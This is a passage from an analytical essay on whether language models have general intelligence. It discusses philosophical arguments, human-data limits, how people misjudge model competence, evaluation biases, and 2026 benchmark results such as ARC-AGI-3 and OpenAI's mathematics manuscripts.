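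Maudlin has a better answer to the claim that we should judge people and machines in the same way. When we hear someone explain a proof, we already know that she has a human brain and went to school, and that knowledge is part of our evidence. He compares this to choosing fruit in a shop. A glance is usually enough, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had worked hard to make fake fruit. In terms of the example with 200 systems, people without an ability may rarely pass a test that machines without it often pass, so it isn't biased to give more weight to a person's pass than to a machine's.

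Some performances could still be strong evidence. Harder and more varied tests should reduce the share of systems that pass without the ability, so olympiads and PhD-level problems provide much better evidence than small talk. The models have also improved since the commentary appeared in February 2026. Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems makes it harder to deny that they perform at expert level in mathematics, but people can still disagree about what that performance shows.

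Some critics think that no performance could settle whether a model has general intelligence. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Feser (2026) compares defining intelligence by the tasks a system can do to defining gold as a yellow metal. That definition doesn't distinguish gold from pyrite, which looks like it. Feser thinks intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. In his view, computers only simulate this, because they respond to the physical form of words and not to their meaning. On this view, a better AI may fool more people but still wouldn't be intelligent.

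The comparison with gold is fair, because a list of tasks doesn't show what produces success at them. But chemists can test for gold, and Feser gives no comparable test for intelligence. He relies instead on how computers work. As far as we know, brain cells also respond only to physical signals, yet people understand words. A commenter on his post asks how children learn what words mean when all they have to go on is physical contact with the world, including other people's behavior. Unless Feser can answer this, running on physical signals doesn't show that a system lacks understanding.

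The dispute in *Nature* settles less about a core of general intelligence than either side's headline suggests. Chen and his co-authors say an intelligent system doesn't need a humanlike design, so the models could meet their definition of general intelligence through thousands of separate skills. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think the models may lack processes that support judgment, error correction and reliable generalisation, but these could be three missing abilities rather than one missing mechanism.

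### Is there a human level to reach?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject an assumption behind both sides' arguments, which are written as though there were a level of general intelligence that the models have or haven't reached. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because the possible goals and environments are so numerous, a system can do very well with some and very badly with others. They argue that combining its performance across all of them into one number requires arbitrary choices about what to count and how much.

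A small example with invented scores shows the problem:

| | Mathematics | Practical planning | Average with equal weights | Average if planning counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Person | 50 | 60 | 55 | 57.5 |

The model has the higher total if both subjects count equally, but the person does if planning counts three times as much. Neither weighting is clearly correct, so we can't tell from the scores which is more intelligent overall.

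Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using humans as the standard. The standard shifts, as it did when computers mastered chess. Humans find language easy and abstract logic hard, and there is no obvious reason why our strengths should define general intelligence. If dolphins were the standard, humans would fall short because we can't navigate by echoes.

They propose calling an intelligence "familiar" if it resembles ours and "strange" if it doesn't. AI is the strangest they know of, because its structure differs from any animal's and it has no evolutionary history. We should therefore expect it to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Their example is image-recognition programs, which can identify objects in a wide range of conditions but go wrong when someone alters a picture in ways that people can't see. Some researchers took this as proof that the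 programs had learned nothing real about the objects, but later work found that they were responding consistently to features of the image that are invisible to us. Optical illusions show that humans have blind spots too, and nobody thinks they prove that we lack general intelligence.

One excellent result, such as a high IQ score, doesn't show that a model has a humanlike range of abilities, just as one absurd mistake doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence. Uneven performance is also weaker evidence against a model than it would be against a person, because we should expect it from something built so differently.

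However, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that reducing intelligence to a single number loses a huge amount of information is partly empirical, and it doesn't fit all the evidence. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that people have several fairly separate kinds of intelligence, but scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together, both in people and in language models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could fairly reply that humans chose those tests, and that the tests cover only a small part of what an intelligent system might do.

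Some comparisons don't depend on how the subjects are weighted. A second model that scored 55 in mathematics and 65 in planning would beat the person in the table under any weighting. A model that outperformed people at every task they care about would be ahead of them on any reasonable scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep an advantage in some areas as long as AI has a different structure from ours.

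Their argument makes "human-level" a poor name for a threshold, but it doesn't rule out a core of general intelligence. Two children with the same capacity to learn could grow up to be a violinist and a tax lawyer. Ranking their adult abilities on one scale would require arbitrary choices, even though the same mechanism produced both.

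## How familiarity with human text affects the judgment

Most people judge a language model by reading what it writes. Because the model learned from human writing, its answers resemble those of capable people, whether or not it works the way they do. Readers have also learned, from a lifetime of reading what people write, to infer a thinking person from a good paragraph. Either effect could make a system without a core of general intelligence look human-level.

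### The human-data ceiling

In his written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski starts by comparing language models to students. GPT-1 wrote roughly like an elementary-school student in 2018, and GPT-2 like a middle-school student a year later. GPT-3 reached high-school level, GPT-4 was like an undergraduate in every subject at once, and by 2024 Claude 3 Opus was like a graduate student. Demski thought it "would seem like an odd coincidence" if progress stopped right around human level.

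Benson-Tilsen replied that it need not be a coincidence, because the models depend so heavily on human data. Training on prediction rewards a model for matching the author, not for improving on her, so progress could stall somewhere within the human range. Demski accepted the point and said it defeats his argument as he had stated it. The point also makes the school comparison less informative. A model that advances from middle-school to graduate-level prose has learned to predict better-educated authors. It may have had to learn to think better to do so, as a pupil would, but we can't tell from the grade level of its prose.

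A model trained on human text can still outperform the average author. Suppose that 60% of the people who write about any given question get it right. The average author then scores 60%, but a model that has learned how common each answer is, and always gives the most common one, scores 100%.

Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list very large numbers, each followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model would have to factor each large number to predict its primes, which is far harder. The training objective therefore rewards abilities that the writer didn't need, though training may not produce them.

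Demski puts the limit of training by prediction at whatever people can produce in large quantities by any means. Training on human preferences raises that limit to people's ability to recognise a good answer, which is often greater than their ability to write one. For example, many people who can't write a good joke can recognise one. The gain is smaller in practice because raters work quickly and the model trained to imitate their judgments does so imperfectly.

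Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can raise the limit on a model's abilities further, since no person has to know how to find the answer. Human data still affect where the search begins. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that 100 attempts will include a success for training to reinforce. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.01%, so training almost never has a success to reinforce. The method is therefore best at extending abilities the model already has in a weak form.

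If this account is right, models should exceed human level first where programs can check the answers, and stay closer to that level where only people can judge them. Results in 2026 fit this fairly well. GPT-6 Astra was nearly perfect on FrontierMath, while Claude Fable 5.2's paper on entrepreneurship was not publishable. But developers have also put enormous effort into mathematics and programming, which could produce the same pattern.

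An attendee at the live debate between Demski and Benson-Tilsen suggested that a model building on what people have written might reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning every conclusion that follows from known facts. Demski would also include whatever one can infer from patterns in those facts. He cites an experiment in which researchers trained models only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the models could sometimes write code for it. Benson-Tilsen thinks this shows only that a model can attach a new name to concepts it already has. If he is right, a model could surpass every human expert at answering questions and still be unable to form the concepts that a new field requires.

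### Thinking that nobody writes down

More fundamentally, Benson-Tilsen worries that text seldom records the false starts behind a discovery. He adds that people couldn't record all of their thinking even if they tried, because introspection doesn't reveal much of it. For example, nobody has noticed by introspection how long new connections between brain cells take to grow after learning. He concludes that a model is trained on the leaps in human thought but not on the process that produced them.

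He accepts that a few mathematicians, including George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how they think, but regards them as exceptions. Textbook proofs usually leave this thinking out. The proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, takes a few lines and omits whatever its discoverer tried first.

Benson-Tilsen's conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. A model might get better at predicting the leaps by developing some version of the process behind them, just as it might get better at predicting prime factors by learning to factor. He agrees that it would seriously weaken his view if the essential algorithms of thought could be recovered from text, but he sees no reason to believe that they can.

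Reinforcement learning may be another source of the missing material. A model working through a hard problem in a long chain of thought makes false starts, and training favours the ways of abandoning them that lead to correct answers. The model can then learn from something like a discovery process, though not a human one. It remains doubtful whether a process learned on checkable problems helps with choosing which problem to work on. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied were good at engineering but bad at making that choice.

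### Seeing a mind in the words

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the simple chatbot ELIZA, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after exchanging a few messages with it, she asked him to leave the room. The "ELIZA effect" is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies look like those of someone who understands.

The secretary knew perfectly well that she was talking to a program, so the effect can occur without anyone mistaking the program for a person. Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much either. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, describe attributing human traits to technology as an automatic response that occurs even in people with advanced technical knowledge. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms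 were common and becoming more so. Researchers who write "the model thinks" may only be using shorthand, without holding any mistaken belief, but such terms can still influence which experiments seem natural.

The design of chatbots encourages the habit. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points to their fluent language and use of "I". She discusses an alternative view, that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or the printing press, that gives people access to what others have learned. Someone who saw a model as a kind of library would be much less likely to give it an IQ test.

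### From good language to good thought

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) says fluent text is so persuasive because we usually assume that anyone good at language must also be good at thinking. This assumption works well for people, because ordinary sentences depend on knowledge and reasoning. You can't sensibly tell someone "You're 15, you can't go to a bar" without knowing something about the law and applying it to that person.

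Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is getting the form of a language right. An English speaker knows, for example, that "a days" is wrong but "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, a grasp of the situation and social skill.

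The distinction between language and thought is based on studies of the human brain. Brain scans show that the areas that process language respond when people read or listen to sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, reason logically or understand computer programs. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

This is good evidence that people can think without language. But the inference from fluent text to thought would fail if a system could have language without thought, and the patients don't show that. Language models are better evidence that this can happen. When Mahowald and colleagues compared continuations of "The meaning of life is", GPT-2's was grammatical, but part of it made no clear sense. They concluded that formal competence appeared in models about the size of GPT-2 and then levelled off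 near human level in English, while functional competence remained patchy and often needed special training.

The philosopher Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, gives a reason not to separate the two so sharply. He notes that the only AI systems that can reason broadly across subjects are those that learned from large amounts of language. Systems that learned from images or games have no comparable ability. He attributes this to language being extremely compressed. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while *War and Peace* takes up about 3. A description in words keeps the facts people care about and drops nearly everything else, which leaves far fewer possibilities to consider when working out what follows.

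If Rothschild is right, mastery of language is better evidence of general reasoning than the brain scans suggest. But he compares systems that learned from language with systems that did not, which tells us little about differences among fluent models. GPT-2 learned from a great deal of text too, and it reasoned badly. Rothschild's view also matters for the idea of a core, because some of the generality would come from language itself, which people developed over thousands of years. A model could use language without having whatever mechanism enabled people to create it.

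### How little much human talk requires

Readers also miss errors because they don't read everything closely. The GPT-2 samples OpenAI published in 2019 included a news story about unicorns that were named after their distinctive horn but had four horns in the next sentence. In another sample, a battle scene in the style of *The Lord of the Rings*, the morning mist cleared and the day turned to dusk. Someone skimming mostly checks whether the tone and key words fit the subject, and in both passages they do. How closely people read depends partly on their interest in the topic, so the same reader may catch the errors in a passage about history but miss those in one about video games.

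Robin Hanson suggests in *Better Babblers* (2017) that much human talk requires only knowing which words go together and which combinations have pleasant associations. After 18 years of grading essays, he thought the median student mostly learns these patterns. He calls speech produced this way babbling, and finds plenty of it in polite conversation and inspirational lectures. Uninformed audiences often think it comes from a deeper understanding than it does. He predicted that machines would first become good at imitating weak student essays, and that people would respond by adopting styles that are harder to imitate.

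Hanson bases his claim on his impressions as a teacher, not on measurements. If he is even partly right, a model with "human-level" small talk has matched people at something they do with little thought, which is weak evidence of how well either would handle a hard problem. Casual chat is therefore not a fair test of human intelligence, though it would also be unfair to compare a model's worst answers with a person's most careful thinking.

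Hanson also suggests detecting babbling by asking a question whose correct answer differs from the one the usual word associations suggest. He says most students get such questions wrong. The models of 2026 no longer write about four-horned unicorns with one horn, but careful reading is no less important. Demski reports that when he asks models to prove new theorems, later versions still make logical errors, and the errors are harder to spot.

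### What people expect from a model

A reader who sees one good answer has to guess what else the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to logic puzzles.

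For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, their reactions were regular enough for a small program to predict fairly well which answers would affect which expectations. The program predicted that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate 46% of the time, and a right one 32%.

People's expectations fit other people better than they fit models. One model correctly worked out which positions some football players held after a series of swaps. This made people more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong. The model also correctly identified what Hume thought morality was based on but got a simple moral question wrong.

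A better model can be less useful if its user assumes that solving hard problems means it can also solve easier ones. Suppose model A can do all arithmetic and nothing else. Its user correctly sees this and asks it only for arithmetic, so every answer is right. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Its user sees it solve a hard problem, assumes it can do all three, and asks for equal amounts of each. A third of B's answers are wrong, although it can do everything A can.

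Vafa and colleagues scored each prediction to measure how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight real models. If b is the estimated probability that people gave to a correct answer, the score is b when the model is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. The weight α reflects how serious mistakes are. For someone who uses the model only when she is at least 50% sure it will be right, α = 1, and for someone who has to be 99% sure, α = 99. The researchers then rescaled the average so that a perfect score is 1.

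| Model | Score if users need to be 50% sure | Score if users need to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion weights) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion weights) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 did best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a lot. With α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on the questions that the model got wrong. GPT-4's score of 0.379 means that people would have given it only about a 38% chance of failing on those questions. This is probably because they had seen it get more things right, which made them more confident in it in general.

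The last column shows how confident people were about questions on which even the best model failed. It doesn't show that users of GPT-4 would suffer more mistakes overall, because after the rescaling, a model that failed on 20% of questions could score about the same as one that failed on 50%. The scores also differ by at most 0.013, come from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, and rely on a program's estimates of what people would think.

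### Longer answers seem more trustworthy

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them. Their 301 participants read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers.

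The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while readers' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal numbers contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached readers.

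In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People trusted long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) more than short ones (24 to 34 words), and trusted both more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra words didn't help them judge, as they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that statistically appears to be due to chance. A smaller result is consistent with this. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that people tended to trust a model's response whatever kind of explanation came with it, and preferred a response with an explanation when they could compare several.

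People did respond sensibly to phrases like "I am not sure". Their estimates were noticeably more accurate in the cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence. So readers can use accurate expressions of doubt, and part of the problem is that answers sound equally certain whether they are right or wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues chose questions with a wide spread of model confidence, and the models answered only 50 to 63% of them correctly. People used to more accurate models would reasonably have expected better, so the experiment may exaggerate how much people overestimate models' accuracy in everyday use. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to check the answers. Both limits matter less for the effect of explanation length, because the long and short explanations accompanied the same questions.

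Both experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. The best models of 2026 are right much more often, so a reader who trusts everything they write will be wrong less often, even if she is no better at spotting mistakes. If mistakes are rarer and better written, she may well have become worse at spotting them.

Training on human ratings could strengthen the effect. If raters like long explanations, a reward model trained on their judgments will give longer answers higher scores. If length alone added 0.4 to the score, the reward model would predict that people prefer the longer of two equally good answers 1/(1 + e^−0.4) ≈ 60% of the time. Further training would then push the language model towards longer answers, so other readers would be judging text already shaped by the raters' preferences.

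These experiments had answer keys, but nobody has one for sentience, the capacity to have feelings. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews use the term "gaming problem" for non-sentient systems that draw on human-written data to mimic behavior likely to persuade people of their sentience. YFile (2023) quotes them as saying that this requires no intention to deceive. When a mouse behaves as if it were in pain, Birch says in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, the best explanation is that it feels something, because it hasn't learned what people find convincing. A language model was trained on countless descriptions of pain, so its claim to be suffering is much weaker evidence. Models may still have feelings, but researchers need evidence that human text can't so easily explain. Birch suggests looking for signs in how a system computes, below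 the level of its behavior. He has also co-written a study, described in Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?*, that avoids self-reports and adapts an experiment on how strong a shock makes a hermit crab abandon its shell. But if such a test is given in words, the model may still be reproducing what people write about avoiding pain.

### The opposite mistake

Someone who knows all this may start to dismiss everything a model does. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that this is also a bias. They distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a test, from competence, which is what it could do under ideal conditions. A student can do well by cheating, or do badly because of panic despite knowing the material. Researchers who study language models often consider that a model may succeed without competence,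 but tend to overlook that a competent model may fail.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for forgetting that something other than the ability under test may cause a failure. The test itself can be such a cause. To find out whether a model has learned that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied", one can ask it which sentence is better or check which sentence it assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank found that the second method often gives better results, presumably because a model can follow a grammatical rule without being good at answering questions about grammar.

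Unequal test conditions can have the same effect. One study found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

A system can contain a good method and still perform badly. Researchers trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The networks had developed a general method but still did badly on new sums, because answers they had memorised earlier interfered with it. They improved once further training removed the memorised answers.

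This approach risks letting defenders of the models excuse any failure. Millière and Rathkopf limit the excuses by requiring that the obstacle actually lowers performance and is separate from the ability under test, but people can still disagree about what is separate. For example, models did worse at letter puzzles when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some took this as a failure to reason by analogy, while others blamed the counting that the shuffled puzzles require, which is hard for a model without tools. This defence is rather weak for someone who thinks the core is an organiser, because an organiser should notice that a task involves counting and find a reliable way to count.

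Millière and Rathkopf also criticise "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a method unlike ours can't be general. Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't add the way children learn to at school, but the test of generality is whether its method works on new sums. A strange method that worked for all numbers would pass that test, unlike a table of memorised sums, however human the table looked.

One could object that human thinking is the right standard, because humans are the only clear example of thinking with language and the models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start from human abilities, but they deny that an ability must work in the human way to count. A definition that includes how human brains implement an ability would exclude machines before anyone ran an experiment.

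A related habit is to redefine intelligence after each machine success. Part of the problem is what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", the tendency to define mental abilities by human examples and then exaggerate how well humans do. Changing a standard can be fair, since a machine's success may show that a task required less than people thought. A simple check is to apply the new standard to people. For example, someone who says that real understanding never depends on how a question is worded can check how often ordinary adults answer differently when a question is reworded.

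### Tests that reduce both biases

A good test should not reward a model for sounding human or penalise it for working differently from people. Judges who don't know whether a person or a model wrote an answer can't openly favour either one, but style may still reveal the source. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking both for answers of the same length and format and, where possible, by grading the results of using an answer. For a repair manual, they could check whether someone who follows it can fix the machine.

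People and models should also get the same instructions, examples, working time and access to notes. Mitchell recommends borrowing controls from research on babies and animals, which psychologists have long had to study without assuming that they think like adults. One control is to change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In a word problem from The Yale Review, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Researchers at Apple added the detail that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, which doesn't change the total. Irrelevant details like this made several models much less accurate.

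A fair version would give the same problems to people and include a third condition that tests for an obstacle. The scores below are invented:

| | Original problems | Irrelevant detail added | Detail added, with a warning that some facts may not matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 84% | 88% |
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 94% |
| Model B | 95% | 70% | 71% |

The first column alone would suggest that both models are better than people, while the first two might suggest that neither can really reason about the problems. The third suggests that model A can ignore irrelevant facts but doesn't do so unprompted, while model B can't ignore them even with a warning. The irrelevant detail also lowers people's scores by six points, so the models' 25-point loss should be compared with six points, not zero.

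Judges could also write down their predictions before seeing the scores, as participants did in the study by Vafa and colleagues. If a judge expected model B to score 90% with the added detail because it had done so well without it, and it scored 70%, the 20-point gap would measure how far her experience with people had misled her. A judge who expected 40% would learn that she had been too dismissive.

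When these controls still leave the cause of a failure unclear, Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model. They warn that researchers can project human ideas there too, since a familiar-looking feature may hardly affect what the model does. Changing the feature, as Lindsey and colleagues did, shows whether the model's answer depends on it.

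## Whether success on new problems would reveal a core

Even a fair test can mislead if the model's training data contains a method for solving it. People on both sides of the debate over whether language models have a core therefore turn to novel tasks. A system with a core should manage these and one with only stored methods should fail, but someone first has to show that the tasks are novel.

### How new is a new problem?

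Ruthenis warns in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that a model may play a new game well just by blending strategies it already knows. He says this is hard to rule out because nobody can measure how different one problem is from another, or tell in which directions it is easy to generalise. He thinks inventing a new field of science would show that a model has a core of general intelligence, but hardly any human scientist could pass that test either.

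In principle, one can define a new task's distance from the training data as the difference in length between the shortest program that solves every task in the training data and the shortest program that solves all of those and the new task. A blend of draughts and Othello might add a few lines, while a game that requires a new kind of reasoning might add thousands. But no general method can find the shortest program (K in Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem), and AI companies keep most of their training data secret.

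Some tests measure a different kind of novelty. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) gave models 155 open-ended scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force, and counted the ideas each model produced before it repeated itself or stopped making sense. An idea counted as new if it differed enough from the model's earlier answers, so a model could do well by listing ideas it had read.

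Researchers could also train a model on a collection of text small enough to search in full. In his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski mentions the BabyLM Challenge, in which models learned from about as much language as people do and reached roughly the level of GPT-2. But GPT-2 couldn't keep track of how many horns a unicorn had, so a model trained on so little text is still likely to be too weak for the most interesting tests.

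### Ideas that a mind works out for itself

Benson-Tilsen thinks the important question is where a mind gets its ideas. He calls an idea "originary" if the mind worked it out instead of copying it. Every new idea is originary, and so is an old idea that someone reinvents. A girl who lays out pebbles and notices that 1 + 3, 1 + 3 + 5 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 are all square numbers has had an originary idea, even though mathematicians have known the pattern since antiquity.

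By this standard, a model doesn't have to discover anything new to humanity, but that makes success harder to recognise. If a language model states the rule about odd numbers, it has almost certainly read the rule somewhere. When a system has read nearly everything, the clearest evidence that it didn't copy an idea is that nobody had the idea before. Researchers could instead remove an idea from the training text and see whether the model reinvents it. But they would also have to remove everything that depends on the idea, and an important idea leaves traces in thousands of documents.

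### An alphabet in the wrong order

An easier method is to alter a familiar task so that the usual answer is wrong. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* describes how Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell did this with letter strings in 2024. If abcd changes to abce, people and language models both say that ijkl should change to ijkm, because the last letter moves on by one. Lewis and Mitchell then swapped b and u in the alphabet, so that b comes after t and qrst should become qrsb. Anyone relying on the ordinary alphabet would answer qrsu. People still did well, but every GPT model tested did worse.

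This result is now mostly of historical interest, and critics blamed it partly on the counting that such puzzles require. Later models have made great progress on similar puzzles, the coloured grids of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), models that answer without step-by-step reasoning still do badly on ARC-AGI-1. The foundation regards models that reason in steps, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3, as the first to show some fluid intelligence.

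The foundation also found signs of a shortcut. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 wrote that green was 3 and magenta was 6. ARC puzzles use those codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successes. A model trained this way has little left to work out in a "new" puzzle. The foundation believes something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally.

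### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, makes such preparation harder. It consists of simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim, so the player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones, which are only a demonstration, and are deliberately different from them.

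The designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each separate solution took 400 lines, a 400-line program that solved both games would show that they were too similar. This is a practical measure of the distance between problems, but it compares the games with each other, not with whatever a company has used for training.

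A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, it earns

level score = (h/a)²

up to a cap. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth only 1/15 of the total. A model that completed just the first level of every such game, in 3.7 times as many actions as the baseline, would score (1/3.7)²/15, or about 0.5%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

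Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. So when the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own context-management system, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the second harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has grasped how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

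Astra also made up a shorthand for each game. One of its plans was to extend mechanism 8 to length 3, retract mechanism 10 to length 2 and then shorten 8 to length 1. Nobody had told it that these shapes were mechanisms or that their lengths mattered, so this looks a little like an originary idea. Ruthenis could reply that the model already had slots for lengths, positions and sequences of moves, and merely filled them with new values.

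### Does the gap belong to the model or the harness?

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra loses its hidden reasoning between moves and keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness keeps that reasoning and condenses long conversations to fit in the prompt. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than with maximum effort in the standard one. It adds that many reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

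Whether a high score is evidence of a core depends partly on what the harness adds. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to study three of the public games and then build harnesses. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Presumably the designers had supplied strategies that suited only some games, so much of the intelligence behind the high score came from them.

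OpenAI's system doesn't supply a strategy for any game. The company had already complained about the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its conversations. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts such settings if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every user.

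Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the model. The people who took the test could remember what they were thinking a move earlier. A person who forgot everything except her notes after each move would also play worse, but we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't reason.

The harder condition still has some merit. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and if the core is an organiser, a model that has one should write down information it is about to lose. Astra did this only moderately well. Oddly, it did worse with low reasoning effort than with none, possibly because with no hidden reasoning it reasoned in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

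The harness can't explain how the best standard score rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months. Training on similar games might explain part of the rise, but outsiders can't check whether Astra was trained on any. ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Problems that nobody had solved

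One advantage of open research problems over invented games is that a model can't have copied a solution nobody had found, though it may have read about every method the solution requires.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. They contain 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems that the company set, a success rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The success rate was lower on Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, which the developer didn't choose, with 2 of 68 open problems solved within a fixed budget.

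About 42% of OpenAI's main results, or roughly 155, come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that more than half still had no such check. OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and corrected others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

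A Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the problem mathematicians had in mind. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that no one had yet confirmed that the two matched. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, raised a similar concern. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean version is probably a correct solution.

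If most of the results survive, they are hard to explain as recall. Only 21% are counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by trying many cases, and most of the others are general proofs. People don't seem to have steered the work much either. According to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that nearly all the results came from one agent given one instruction, although some took several attempts. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders mostly can't check this.

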